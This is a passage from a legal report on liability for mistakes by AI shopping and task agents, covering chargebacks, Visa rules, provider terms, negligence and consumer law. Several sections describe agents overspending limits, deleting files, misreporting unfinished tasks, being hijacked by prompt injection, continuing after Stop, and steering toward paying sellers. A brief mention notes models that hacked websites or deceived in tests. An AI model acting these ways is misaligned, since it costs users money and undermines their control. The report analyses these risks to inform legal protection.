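A chargeback is the card networks' procedure for moving the loss from a disputed payment from the cardholder's bank back to the merchant. If an agent buys a $200 coat and the user disputes the charge, the bank can use a chargeback to try to recover the $200 from the merchant.

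1. The card issuer credits her $200 and files a dispute under a code that matches her complaint. Visa's code is 10.4 if she says she did not authorize an online purchase, and 13.3 if the goods were not as described. Mastercard's equivalents are 4837 and 4853.
2. The network passes the dispute to the acquirer, the bank or processor that handles the merchant's card payments. The acquirer takes the $200 back from the merchant and usually charges a fee.
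3. The merchant accepts the loss or contests it with evidence, such as the order confirmation, proof of delivery or a signed mandate.
4. If the issuer rejects the evidence, the two sides can ask the network for a final ruling.
5. A merchant that loses has no payment and a fee to cover, and may not get the coat back. If it cannot pay, the acquirer bears the loss.

Visa generally allows 120 days for a dispute. For goods not as described, SeamlessChex, a payments company, reports that the period starts when the user buys or receives the goods, whichever is later. A user who has missed Regulation Z's 60-day deadline may therefore still get a chargeback, but only if her issuer chooses to file one.

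The merchant usually pays for an agent's mistake because a chargeback runs between the card issuer and the merchant's side and does not involve the agent's developer. Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026), a guide from a company that sells chargeback services to merchants, finds no card network rule that makes an agent platform liable. Platforms also disclaim this liability in their own terms. For example, OpenAI's terms for ChatGPT Wallet state that OpenAI is not the merchant and does not fund refunds or chargebacks unless the law requires it.

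By default, the merchant also bears the loss from online fraud. The loss moves to the card issuer if the buyer completes 3-D Secure, a check in which the issuer confirms the buyer's identity. Agents often fail this check. According to *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, by the law firm FBT Gibbons, the issuer's system detects a data-center address and no typing or screen activity, then asks for a code or fingerprint that the agent cannot supply. The firm adds that an agent's purchase fits neither of the card networks' two categories, because the cardholder isn't present to authenticate it and a shop the agent has just chosen has no earlier permission to charge the card.

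Merchants that accept agents through a card network's own program are better off. Suresh, writing for the payment processor Worldpay in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, explains that under these programs the issuer generally carries the fraud risk if the agent authenticated properly and used a valid payment token. A complaint that the agent misunderstood its instructions is not a fraud claim, and Suresh finds no clear answer on who bears that loss.

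### The card networks' rules for agents

Visa released its first agent payment rules on April 18, 2026 (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*, 2026). Chargeflow describes the October 24 edition, which has the rules in section 4.1.23. They cover providers registered with Visa. Before storing a card or acting on instructions, a provider must obtain the cardholder's consent and verify their identity. Each instruction must have an expiry date, and the agent may buy only within the criteria the cardholder set. An order confirmation must stay available for at least 120 days. Visa can disqualify a provider from the program.

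Clause 4.1.23.10 matters most to users. According to Chargeflow, it makes the cardholder responsible for any action of the agent provider. TinyFish's *When the first agent purchase gets disputed* quotes the wording as "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". This is in tension with the duty to stay within the cardholder's criteria, because if an agent ignores a $400 limit, it breaks Visa's rules but she is still responsible.

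Read broadly, the clause makes the cardholder bear every loss the agent causes. Read narrowly, it treats her as if she had clicked "buy" herself, so she cannot call the purchase fraud but can still dispute a charge for goods that never came. The quoted wording supports the narrow reading, as does a remark by Nelsen, a Visa executive, in PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents ‘Intelligent Commerce’ Superpowers*, that consumers keep their Visa card protections when an agent pays. Section 4.1.23 has no dispute procedure of its own, and TinyFish found no agent-specific dispute code in either major network's public guides.

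Mastercard has no comparable clause in its public Transaction Processing Rules, and FBT Gibbons found that those rules don't address agents. Its Agent Pay program instead issues card tokens tied to a registered agent, records before the sale what the buyer intends to purchase, and helps merchants recognize registered agents. A dispute over the agent's choice falls under Mastercard's ordinary rules, and that record may serve as evidence.

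American Express has gone furthest for the user. On April 14, 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported, it announced protection against erroneous purchases by registered agents. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* sets these conditions:

- The card is a U.S. credit card from American Express, and the agent is registered and uses the company's developer kit.
- The agent has sent American Express a purchase intent that the cardholder authenticated, and the purchase deviates from it.
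- The cardholder has started a return with the merchant, where a return is possible.

The protection covers the full price and other reasonable charges that the error directly caused. American Express may refuse claims based on subjective wishes such as "best" or "really nice", and it can change the terms at any time. When it published these conditions, it described the protection as a future benefit and said that agent registration was still in development and full terms would follow. A user should confirm that the protection is in force and that her agent is registered before relying on it.

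### What a network rule can change

Network rules are contracts among the network, banks, merchants and registered providers. They can shift a loss between the issuer and the merchant. They can also give cardholders more protection than the law requires, as American Express proposes to do and as the 120-day period often does, but a network can withdraw that extra protection.

A card network cannot increase a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use. Under section 1026.12(b)(4), an agreement between cardholder and issuer overrides the legal limit only if it lowers her liability. Network rules also don't excuse an issuer from investigating a billing error on time. If an issuer rejects a claim by citing Visa's clause 4.1.23.10, the user can reply that Regulation Z sets the issuer's duties.

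The clause can still hurt her indirectly. State law determines whether an agent had authority, and a user's agreement to take responsibility for everything a provider does is evidence that it did. That makes little difference if the agent exceeded its limit, because the official interpretation already puts that loss on her. If an attacker hijacked the agent, the issuer would have to argue that she authorized a stranger in advance, the same weak argument a bank would need when relying on its own terms.

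### Buyer's remorse

Merchants fear that customers who regret a purchase will blame the agent. Goodwin warns of "buyer's remorse dressed up as a Regulation Z dispute", because a consumer who dislikes the agent's choice has an incentive to call it a failure of delivery. Suresh expects false claims that "my agent went rogue" and says issuers tend to side with the cardholder. The merchant also has less evidence than usual, because the network address and device behind the order belong to the agent's platform, and there may be no browsing history to show that a person compared options and chose one.

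Repeated disputes can cost a shop more than the disputed sales. From April 2026, Visa's monitoring program generally covers U.S. merchants whose fraud reports and disputes total at least 1,500 a month and at least 1.5% of online sales. In a hypothetical example from Chargeflow, a shop has a dispute rate of 0.6% on ordinary orders. If AI agents placed a fifth of its orders and customers disputed 6% of those, its overall dispute rate would be 1.68%.

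These warnings come from firms that advise merchants or sell them protection, but the problem they describe is real. An honest user has no accurate code to choose, so she is tempted to pick "I did not authorize this" even though she set the agent to work.

Still, regret is not a billing error, and an issuer that investigates properly should reject a non-delivery claim when the shop can prove it delivered. Suresh concedes that merchants can often win disputes in which the shopper didn't like the agent's choice, though each one costs money to fight. Signed mandates let a merchant distinguish a purchase that broke the user's conditions from one the user merely regrets. If the order came through a registered provider, the merchant can also cite Visa's clause on cardholder responsibility against a false fraud claim.

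Goodwin advises merchants to put refund terms where the user will see them before the agent completes the purchase. Large merchants can also use contracts to make the agent's platform bear the cost of disputed sales. Small shops usually lack the bargaining power to do this, so the objection is strongest for them. But it supports charging the developer, not a user with a genuine complaint.

### Ana's $1,450 flight on a credit card

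Suppose that in Case 1 the agent paid with Ana's credit card on the airline's ordinary checkout.

She would probably recover nothing by claiming unauthorized use, because she gave the agent her card to buy a flight and the airline had no sign that the agent was exceeding her limit. Her position would be stronger if a system such as Google's protocol had sent her signed $400 cap to the issuer and the issuer had approved the $1,450 charge anyway. She could then argue that an issuer with her limit in its own records cannot rely on what the airline believed. If a court agreed and she had not used the ticket, she would owe at most $50.

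A billing error claim also fails here, because the airline supplied the ticket that the agent ordered. She would recover the full $1,450 if the airline had described the ticket as changeable and then issued one that was not. Even if her claim is weak, she can withhold payment while the issuer investigates, as long as she makes the claim in good faith.

A claim against the airline would not help her either, because the contract most likely binds her. But if she has a right to cancel, for example under the airline's terms, and the airline refuses a refund, she could assert her refund claim against the card issuer. She could do so only while the charge is unpaid and only if the purchase is within the distance limit.

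Ana should recover the whole $1,450 if her American Express card is eligible, her agent is registered and the protection is in force. Her instruction was specific about both price and changeability, so the agent's deviation is easy to verify. She would first have to ask the airline to take the ticket back.

In her notice to the issuer, Ana should write that an AI agent bought a ticket outside her instructions, and attach those instructions and the booking. If she claims to know nothing about the purchase, the agent's records, which she will need for a claim against the developer, will contradict her.

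## Contract, agency and negligence claims against the agent's developer

Payment law rarely lets users recover money that an agent spent by mistake, and it does not cover deleted files. For those losses, the user has to claim against the company that built the agent. The payment statutes do not settle such disputes, so courts will decide them case by case under the common law, as Goodwin observes. The user can argue that the company broke its contract, breached the duties a human agent would owe, or was negligent. The company will cite its terms of service to defend against each claim.

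### The terms of four providers

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all make American consumers responsible for what their agents do, but their other clauses differ. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* took effect on January 1, 2026, and its *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, add a section on agents. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) date from October 8, 2025, and ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms, captured the same version a year later. Google (2026) revised its general terms on July 30. Its clause on agents is in a help page, *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, which a user can argue is a warning and not part of the contract. Microsoft's (2025) terms for its Copilot assistant took effect on October 24, 2025, and also bind the user to its general Services Agreement.

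| Clause | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's acts | User responsible, and must oversee the agent | User responsible for "all Actions" | User responsible, even for mistakes and unexpected purchases | User "solely responsible" |
| Warranties | None | None | None | None |
| Most the company will pay | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | 12 months' fees or $200, whichever is greater; no limit for gross negligence or willful misconduct | Left to the Services Agreement |
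| Indemnity from consumers | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Where disputes go | Arbitration, with a 30-day opt-out; small claims court allowed | San Francisco courts | Santa Clara County courts | Arbitration |
| Class actions | Waived | No waiver | No waiver | Waived |

A user who has paid $20 a month for a year can recover at most $240 from OpenAI or Google and $120 from Anthropic. On a free account, the limit is $100 with OpenAI or Anthropic and $200 with Google. None of these sums would cover Ana's $600 recovery bill or her $1,450 flight. Anthropic's terms also exclude all damages, including direct ones, so its cap applies only if a court rejects that exclusion. OpenAI excludes indirect losses, including lost data, which would affect a claim for Ana's photographs, but the price of an unwanted purchase is probably a direct loss.

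An indemnity is a user's promise to cover the company's costs when someone else sues it. If Nick Davidov's wife had sued Anthropic over her photographs, the company could have asked him to pay, because its indemnity covers claims related to his use of the agent's actions. He would have a defense, since California law governs the terms and courts there usually do not read a general indemnity as covering a company's own active negligence.

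A user can opt out of OpenAI's arbitration clause by submitting a form within 30 days of opening the account, or take an individual claim to small claims court, which in California hears individuals' claims of up to $12,500. The class-action waiver is a bigger obstacle, because few lawyers will take on a single $600 loss. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that federal arbitration law overrides a California rule against such waivers. Unfair arbitration procedures are easier to challenge. In *Heckman v. Live Nation* (2024), a federal appeals court refused to enforce Ticketmaster's arbitration clause, partly because rulings in a few test cases could bind customers who had no chance to be heard. Microsoft (2026) changed its arbitration provider from the American Arbitration Association to JAMS for cases begun after September 30, 2026, so the rules that apply depend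 on when a user files.

The user also has to identify a promise that the company broke, and the terms contain very few. She might rely on a description of a safeguard, such as the one in Google's help page *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps*, which says the company's agent for long-running tasks is "designed to ask" before it makes purchases or modifies data. Google would reply that describing a design does not guarantee a result. She could also argue that the company accepted her $400 limit when its agent took on the task. That argument is stronger if she set the limit in a field the developer provided for it than if she typed it into a chat.

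### When the terms fail

The terms bind the user only if the site gave her reasonably conspicuous notice of them and she clearly agreed to them. A checkbox beside a link to the terms is normally enough, so most users will need another ground for challenging them.

A court can refuse to enforce an unconscionable term, and the Future of Privacy Forum reports a suggestion that disclaimers putting all responsibility on the user may be unconscionable. Under California law, which governs the terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the user must show unfairness both in how the contract was formed and in its content, though strong proof of one can make up for weaker proof of the other. A take-it-or-leave-it contract involves some unfairness in how it was formed, and surprise adds to it. Microsoft's October 2025 terms, for example, described Copilot as "for entertainment purposes only" and also made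 the user responsible for every action it took.

A user who challenges only the liability cap will probably lose. In *Lewis v. YouTube* (2015), a California appeals court enforced YouTube's limit on liability against a user whose channel the company had deleted and then restored without its comments. Companies can also argue that a $20 subscription would cost far more if it insured every purchase. Anthropic's terms are easier to challenge because they both exclude all damages and require consumers to indemnify the company, but a court could strike out the worst part and keep the cap.

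Gross negligence is a more reliable ground but harder to prove. In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), which arose from a child's drowning at a city camp, the California Supreme Court held that a release signed in advance generally cannot cover gross negligence, meaning a lack of even scant care or an extreme departure from ordinary conduct. In *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), New York's highest court held that the same principle defeats clauses limiting damages to a nominal sum, and $100 could fairly be called nominal. A single wrong deletion by a product with ordinary safeguards would not be gross negligence, but releasing an agent with no check on deletion might be if the developer knew it kept erasing folders. A California statute also voids contracts that exempt a company from responsibility for fraud, willful injury or breaking the law, which mainly helps with claims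 under consumer protection statutes.

European consumers are much better protected. Under the EU's 1993 directive on unfair terms, a term that was not individually negotiated is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. An unfair term does not bind the consumer, but the rest of the contract continues, and courts must consider fairness even if she doesn't raise it. The directive lists terms that may be unfair, including inappropriate limits on her rights when the company performs badly. In *Aziz* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice asked whether a company dealing fairly could reasonably assume that the consumer would have accepted the term in individual negotiations. A consumer might accept responsibility for her own badly worded instructions, but it is hard to imagine one agreeing to pay for the developer's faults.

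The directive exempts plainly worded terms that define the main subject of the contract from its fairness test. A company could claim this exemption by arguing that it sells an experimental agent working under the user's supervision, but the argument is weak because a clause on who pays for errors does not define the service. German law goes further and bars standard terms that exclude liability for gross negligence. The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 applies the same fairness test, bars traders from excluding liability for death or injury caused by negligence, and in effect makes compulsory arbitration unfair for claims up to £5,000. These laws are part of the reason OpenAI's American terms do not apply in Europe and Anthropic has separate terms for British consumers. Google does not offer Gemini Spark in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK.

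### Whether the company owes an agent's duties

A human agent has to follow the principal's instructions, act with reasonable care, and put the principal's interests first. The company that runs an AI agent can owe the user these duties, though the program itself cannot. The user would have to show that the company agreed to act on her behalf and under her control.

If the duties apply, they provide a simple way to measure the user's loss. *AI Agents and the Law* describes a human agent who has authority to spend $100 on a delivery, spends $150, and has to pay the extra $50. By that measure, the company would owe Ana $1,050 for her flight. She could instead ask for the whole $1,450, since she did not want a non-refundable ticket at any price.

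The case for the duties starts from the fact that the company hosts the agent, chooses the model, writes the standing instructions and often stores the user's logins. Anthropic's terms describe the service as taking actions "on your behalf". A travel agency that replaced its staff with software would still be selling the same service, so its customers should arguably keep the protection they had before. The contract's label for the relationship is not decisive, because under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* a court looks at the facts of the relationship.

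Arguably, the developer is not the user's agent, because it supplies a tool. If a user, Ana, wants a flight, nobody at the company knows that, and she can direct the software but not the company. Terms that make her responsible for every action the software takes are also hard to reconcile with a promise by the company to obey her. *AI Agents and the Law* adds that a human agent agrees to the principal's control and faces penalties for misconduct, whereas software does neither.

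The contracts do not settle whether developers owe users an agent's duties. Loyal Agents, a project that wants providers to accept defined duties of loyalty and care, reviewed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and xAI's Grok in April 2026. None of the four providers accepted an agent's duties or expressly denied them. Outside consumer products, a lawsuit against Workday, which makes hiring software, offers some support for treating developers as agents. According to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), a court let discrimination claims proceed on the theory that Workday's screening tool functioned as an agent of the employers using it, so a software vendor can face an agent's liability for work its program does. But the court was applying discrimination law, and the people suing were rejected applicants, not the employers for whom Workday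 was supposedly acting.

A court is more likely to find these duties where the company hosts the agent, holds the user's credentials and earns money from the shops. The argument for them is very weak when the agent is a free program that the user runs on her own machine.

### Hidden instructions and loyalty

Loyalty is the duty that the company is most likely to breach on purpose. *AI Agents and the Law* gives the example of a user who asks for an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $450 and at $425, but picks the $450 offer because its company has a deal with that seller. The agent has followed the user's instruction, and she may never learn that the cheaper offer existed. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty.

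The developer could make the agent prefer partner shops by adding one sentence to its standing instructions, which the user normally doesn't see. The agent would then have conflicting instructions from the developer and the user, and only the developer would know about the conflict.

Agency law's usual remedy suits this harm because a disloyal agent must hand over what it gained from the breach, so the user need not prove that she would have found the $425 offer. A principal can consent to a conflict of interest, but only after the agent discloses the important facts. Microsoft discloses in its terms that Copilot "may include advertising", which probably isn't specific enough to cover a secret commission on a particular purchase.

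It is hard for the user to prove that the company was disloyal. A model can favor a well-known shop because of its training data, without anyone instructing it to, and that would be a flaw rather than disloyalty. To show which happened, the user needs the full text that the harness sent to the model, which she may be able to get only through a lawsuit. If the company concealed a paid preference, she may also have a claim for misleading conduct under consumer protection law, which does not require her to prove that the company was her agent.

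### Negligence

A negligence claim requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, causation and a kind of loss the law compensates. The user does not have to show that the developer was her agent.

People and companies generally owe a duty to take reasonable care not to injure others or damage their property. Foreseeability supports that duty, and developers' own warnings help the user show it. Google's help page for its Chrome agent lists errors such as completing a purchase without permission, ordering the wrong quantity and reporting an unfinished task as done, so Google could hardly argue that such errors were unforeseeable. But the same warnings help the company argue that the user knew the risk and should have watched the agent.

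To decide whether there was a breach, courts often weigh the burden of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in which leaving out a precaution is careless if its burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) times the size of the loss (L).

Suppose an agent wrongly erases files worth $600 in one tidying task out of 10,000. The expected loss is 6 cents per task. Moving files to a trash folder instead of erasing them costs almost nothing, so a developer that left out this safeguard was probably careless. Asking Ana to approve each of 5,000 photographs would take her hours, so a developer could reasonably decide against it.

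The same reasoning applies to the three faults that users are most likely to allege:

- **A missing approval step.** A pause before a non-refundable purchase is cheap. If the company designed a pause and the log shows that none occurred, the user has proof that a safeguard failed. She still has to show that the company was careless in building or testing it.
- **Excessive permissions.** An agent asked to tidy one folder rarely needs the power to erase every other folder. Google limits its Chrome agent to the sites and actions relevant to the task, which suggests that such limits are practical.
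- **A known weakness left open.** Google's help pages describe prompt injection in detail. No developer can yet prevent it completely, and reasonable care does not require the impossible. The better argument is that the developer failed to limit what a hijacked agent could do, for example by requiring a person to approve any payment to a new recipient.

The design of a stop button could also be a breach. When a user clicks Stop in Chrome's side panel, Gemini Spark tries to find a way to continue the task and may switch to a browser on a remote computer. To cancel the task, the user has to click Stop in Spark's own text box. Someone who clicked the wrong button while the agent was buying something could reasonably call that design careless.

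Replit announced several improvements after its agent deleted Jason Lemkin's data, but under the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff cannot use a later safety measure to prove earlier negligence. A court may admit it to show that the safer design was feasible, if the company disputes that. Frankfurt Kurnit cautions, according to PYMNTS, that what counts as reasonable care today may look negligent once industry standards are established.

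To prove causation, the user must show that the precaution would have prevented the loss. An approval screen would not have helped someone who approves everything without reading. In Case 2, the developer will also argue that the attacker caused the loss. That defense is weak if the precaution was meant to stop this kind of attack, because the law does not excuse a careless party merely because a foreseeable criminal exploited the carelessness. A California law in force since January 2026 also bars the developer from arguing that the AI itself caused the harm.

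### The economic loss rule

Even if a user proves duty, breach and causation, the economic loss rule generally bars a negligence claim for purely financial loss, meaning loss without injury to a person or to other property. Courts justify the rule on the grounds that parties to a contract can divide financial risks between themselves, and that one careless act can cause financial losses to an almost unlimited number of people.

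California applies the rule strictly between parties to a contract. In *Sheen v. Wells Fargo* (2022), a homeowner claimed that his bank had negligently handled his requests to modify his loans. The state's supreme court rejected the claim because his loss was purely financial and arose from the loan contracts. An agent developer would cite this case against any user who had accepted its terms.

The economic loss rule probably defeats two of Ana's three negligence claims. The $1,450 she spent on the flight is a purely financial loss. So is the $3,000 transfer, even though a criminal was involved, because no specific item of her property was damaged. She would have to recover those sums in contract, through her card issuer or bank, or through a claim that the company was her agent. Breach of an agent's duty of loyalty usually falls outside the rule, so her lawyer has good reason to plead it.

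Ana's $600 claim for the photographs has the best chance, if a court treats digital files as property. New York's highest court held in *Thyroff v. Nationwide* (2007) that a person can sue over the wrongful taking of electronic records, as they can for paper ones. But a California appeals court held in *Ward General Insurance v. Employers Fire* (2003) that losing a database without damage to the machine was not a physical loss under an insurance policy. Neither case concerned negligence, so a court could decide either way. Family photographs are easier to think of as property than a company's sales records. If a court did treat them as property, Ana's recovery costs would be the cost of repairing the damage.

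If Ana's negligence claim survives, the wording of the cap matters. Anthropic's cap expressly covers negligence, and Google's covers all liability relating to its terms. OpenAI's limits its liability "under these terms", and Ana could argue that a duty imposed by negligence law does not arise under the terms. California courts read such clauses strictly against the company that wrote them, so the argument is worth making, though OpenAI would reply that the clause plainly covers use of the service. The cap does not bind someone who never agreed to the terms, such as Davidov's wife.

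### The company that supplies only the model

A user of an agent like Cursor may have no contract with the model provider. Without one, the user has no promise to enforce against the provider, and the provider may have no contractual cap on its liability to the user.

If a harness developer's terms extend its liability limits to its suppliers, the model provider can use those limits against a user it never dealt with. OpenAI's consumer terms extend the limits to its suppliers, and Anthropic's extend them to its service providers. Google's terms give no rights to other companies. According to Frankfurt Kurnit, as PYMNTS reports, contracts between the developer and the provider do not bind the user, and courts may look closely at a disclaimer by a company that designed or controlled the agent.

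Without a contract, negligence is the main common-law claim against the model provider. Ana would argue that the provider trained a model that follows hidden instructions on web pages. The provider would answer that it did not decide to give the model a bank login or leave out an approval step, and that no model resists such instructions completely. This defense is persuasive if the harness added no safeguards, but less so if the provider advertised the model as safe for handling payments.

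The economic loss rule applies here too, with a narrow exception for a special relationship. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), the California Supreme Court let a restaurant sue a contractor for profits lost through slow building work, although the contractor's agreement was with the restaurant's landlord. The work was on the restaurant's premises, so harm to that one business was easy to foresee. A model provider also sells its product for others to use in serving their customers, but there are millions of those customers, and the court has since refused to extend the exception to large groups who merely suffer foreseeable financial loss.

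Someone who installs an open-source agent such as OpenClaw and buys access to a model with her own developer key has a contract with the model provider, usually on business terms. Anthropic applies its commercial terms to anyone using such a key. Loyal Agents found that OpenAI's business agreement includes a clause denying that OpenAI is the customer's agent, while its consumer terms do not. A person who uses an open-source agent only for personal tasks may therefore have accepted a contract written for companies.

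## Consumer protection law

Consumer protection statutes help users most where contract and negligence claims against a developer are weakest. They make a company liable for what it claims, hides or designs, even if its terms promised nothing, the loss is purely financial and nobody can prove carelessness. But a company that described its agent accurately and gave users a fair chance to stop a purchase has probably not broken them when the agent books the wrong flight. Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026) found no law in force in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom that specifically addresses purchases by AI agents, so users have to rely on general rules.

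### The federal tests

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it, using separate tests for unfairness and deception.

A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably about something material, meaning something likely to affect what they buy or do. Intent is irrelevant. A company also needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim when it makes the claim. If a developer advertises that its agent asks before spending money, but its own tests show that the agent fails to ask in one purchase out of 50, the claim is deceptive from the day it appears. If thorough tests had found no failures, one later lapse would probably not make a claim that the agent is "designed to ask" deceptive, though it would disprove a claim that it "always asks".

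Unfairness concerns conduct and design, so it can apply to a company that made no false statement. The practice must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. A small loss to each of many people counts as substantial injury. Disputes about agents will usually concern whether the user could have avoided the loss. A developer will argue that the user could have turned on approvals. That argument is strong if she turned them off after a clear warning, but weak if they were off by default.

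The FTC's current chair, Andrew Ferguson, has read the unfairness test narrowly. Zweifel-Keegan recounts in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that Ferguson dissented in 2024 when the FTC penalized Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake reviews. Ferguson argued that unfairness requires proof of substantial, unavoidable injury. The FTC later vacated its order against Rytr. The test is easier to meet when an agent has itself emptied someone's account than when other people might misuse a writing tool.

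A 2010 statute also bans abusive practices in consumer finance. A practice is abusive if it materially interferes with a consumer's understanding of a product's terms, or if it takes unreasonable advantage of her lack of understanding, her inability to protect herself, or her reasonable reliance on the company to act in her interests. The reliance ground suits agents well, since people delegate to an agent expecting it to act for them. But the ban covers only companies that offer consumer financial products and those companies' service providers. A developer whose wallet product moves the user's money might be covered, while the developer of a general browser agent probably would not.

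Users cannot sue under either federal statute, and the FTC has limited power to get their money back. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the FTC could not use its usual route to court to obtain refunds. The agency can still obtain them if a company broke a specific rule or certain other statutes. Otherwise, it must first win an administrative order and then prove that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. An honest developer's badly designed approval step would probably not meet that standard.

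### State statutes

Every state has a law against deceptive practices, and most let consumers sue. Some of these laws also cover unfair practices, and courts in states such as Massachusetts look to the FTC's interpretations for guidance. Users in New York can sue only over deceptive practices. The table assumes that a false claim about the agent caused Ana's $1,450 loss in Case 1.

| State | Notice before suing | Damages | Most Ana could recover |
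|---|---|---|---|
| California | 30 days | Actual damages, and punitive damages in serious cases | $1,450 plus any punitive damages |
| Massachusetts | 30 days | Actual damages or $25; double or triple for a knowing violation | $4,350 |
| New Jersey | None | Triple damages in every successful case | $4,350 |
| New York | None | Actual damages or $50; multiplied damages only up to $1,000 | $1,450 |
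| Texas | 60 days | Economic loss; up to triple for a knowing violation | $4,350 |

In all five states, a consumer who wins can also recover legal fees, which makes lawyers more willing to take small claims. The notice alone can lead to a settlement. In Massachusetts, a consumer who rejects a reasonable offer made within the 30 days may recover no more than that offer.

Several obstacles remain. The user must show that the practice caused her loss, which is hard if she never saw the advertisement. The leading providers' terms choose California law, so a user elsewhere may first have to argue that her own state's statute still applies. The California statute in the table, the Consumers Legal Remedies Act, covers people who buy or lease "goods or services", which leaves out users of a free agent. In *Ferrington v. McAfee* (2010), a federal court in California held that software was neither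 a good nor a service. A user could answer that a hosted agent performs work for her, which makes it seem much more like a service than a program on a disk.

That dispute doesn't arise under California's broader Unfair Competition Law, but private plaintiffs can get only restitution, the return of what the company took from them. For Ana, that might mean her subscription fees but not the fare, which went to the airline. An arbitration clause generally applies to all these claims.

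### Applying the tests to agents

Specific claims about reliability or safety create the most risk for a developer. A court would treat "smart" or "your perfect assistant" as sales talk that nobody reasonably relies on, but "cannot spend more than your limit" is a factual claim that the user can test against the agent's log. A developer that says its agent resists hidden instructions needs evidence for that too.

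The closest precedent for default settings that let an agent buy without the user's approval is the FTC's case over Amazon's app store, where children ran up charges inside games without a parent's password. A federal court held in 2016 that billing parents without their authorization was unfair, and more than $70 million in charges became eligible for refunds. Epic Games later paid $245 million to settle FTC claims that Fortnite's button layout led players into unwanted purchases with a single press. A developer could argue that both cases differ from its own because its user did ask for a purchase. That argument is weaker if the user asked the agent only to look, as Fowler did with the eggs.

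In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court let the FTC proceed with its claim that a hotel company's poor security was an unfair practice, even though the direct cause of the loss was hackers who stole the card details of more than 619,000 guests. A user whose agent was hijacked could make a similar argument under a state statute against a developer that let the agent pay any new recipient without asking.

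**Steering toward sellers who pay.** The Future of Privacy Forum warns that a provider may break antitrust and consumer protection law if it charges sellers to have its agent list their goods, or if it favors its own goods. Hidden payments are the easiest to challenge. In 2020 LendEDU, a loan comparison site, paid $350,000 to settle FTC claims that it had sold places in rankings it called objective. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau applied the reliance ground of the abusiveness test to such steering in 2024, then withdrew that guidance in May 2025, though the statute has not changed. Steering could also affect prices. Consumer Federation of America's *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends* describes agents as a dream scenario for surveillance pricing, in which a seller uses personal data to set each shopper's price.

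A federal statute on online subscriptions requires sellers to state their terms clearly, get express informed consent before any charge and provide a simple way to stop the charges. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion for refunds, to settle claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without proper consent and made canceling difficult. If an agent accepts a free trial that renews at full price, the user can argue that she never gave informed consent herself. The statute does not specify whether an agent can consent for her.

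### Enforcement up to December 2026

The FTC's cases on false AI claims have concerned what companies said about their products. DoNotPay advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human one, and paid $193,000 in a settlement finalized in February 2025. Workado claimed 98% accuracy for a tool that detects AI-written text, but independent testing found 53% on general writing. Its 2025 settlement required it to notify customers but not to pay anything. In 2024, Texas settled with Pieces Technologies over the error rate the company advertised for its medical software, also without a payment. An agent developer that advertised a precise but untested safety figure would face much the same legal risk.

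The FTC's inquiries into Anthropic and OpenAI concern security incidents more than shopping. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that an FTC spokesperson had confirmed the subpoenas, part of a probe begun in the summer. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reported that each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The demands followed incidents in which unreleased models had hacked websites or acted deceptively in tests. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reported that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on October 26. The people harmed in such incidents were mostly outsiders, not users who had delegated a task, but the demand for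 marketing materials could still produce evidence for users' deception claims.

According to Zweifel-Keegan, Ferguson said in September that it was too early for new laws on agents and that audit trails "tell the real story". He objected to talking about agents as if they were people, because when someone tells a tool to do something, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He was warning companies not to blame their agents, but a developer could use the same comparison to blame the user, who also told the tool to do something.

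Eight states sued OpenAI in October under their own consumer protection laws. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports accusations of dangerous medical advice and harmful conversations with vulnerable users. Arkansas is seeking $10,000 per violation and a pause on testing advanced models (Stan, 2026, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*). Such penalties normally go to the state. No user appears to have received money from any of these cases or inquiries for something an AI agent did.

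### Faulty digital services in Europe

In the EU, a 2019 directive on digital content and services requires an agent to conform to the contract. It must match its description, have the functions the contract promised, and do what consumers can reasonably expect, taking account of the provider's public statements. The directive covers paid services and most free services that collect personal data. For a continuing service, the provider has to prove that the agent conformed when the fault appeared. This helps consumers, who would otherwise have to prove the fault without the provider's logs. The provider can lower the standard only by telling the consumer specifically how the agent falls short and having her accept that separately, so a general warning that "AI can make mistakes" is not enough.

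The provider must first fix the service without charge and within a reasonable time. If it cannot or will not, the consumer can reduce the price or, unless the defect is minor, end the contract. The provider must then refund her within 14 days, but only the subscription fees for the period when the agent was faulty. National law determines whether she can also recover the cost of an unwanted flight the agent booked. German law allows damages and presumes that the provider was at fault unless it proves otherwise.

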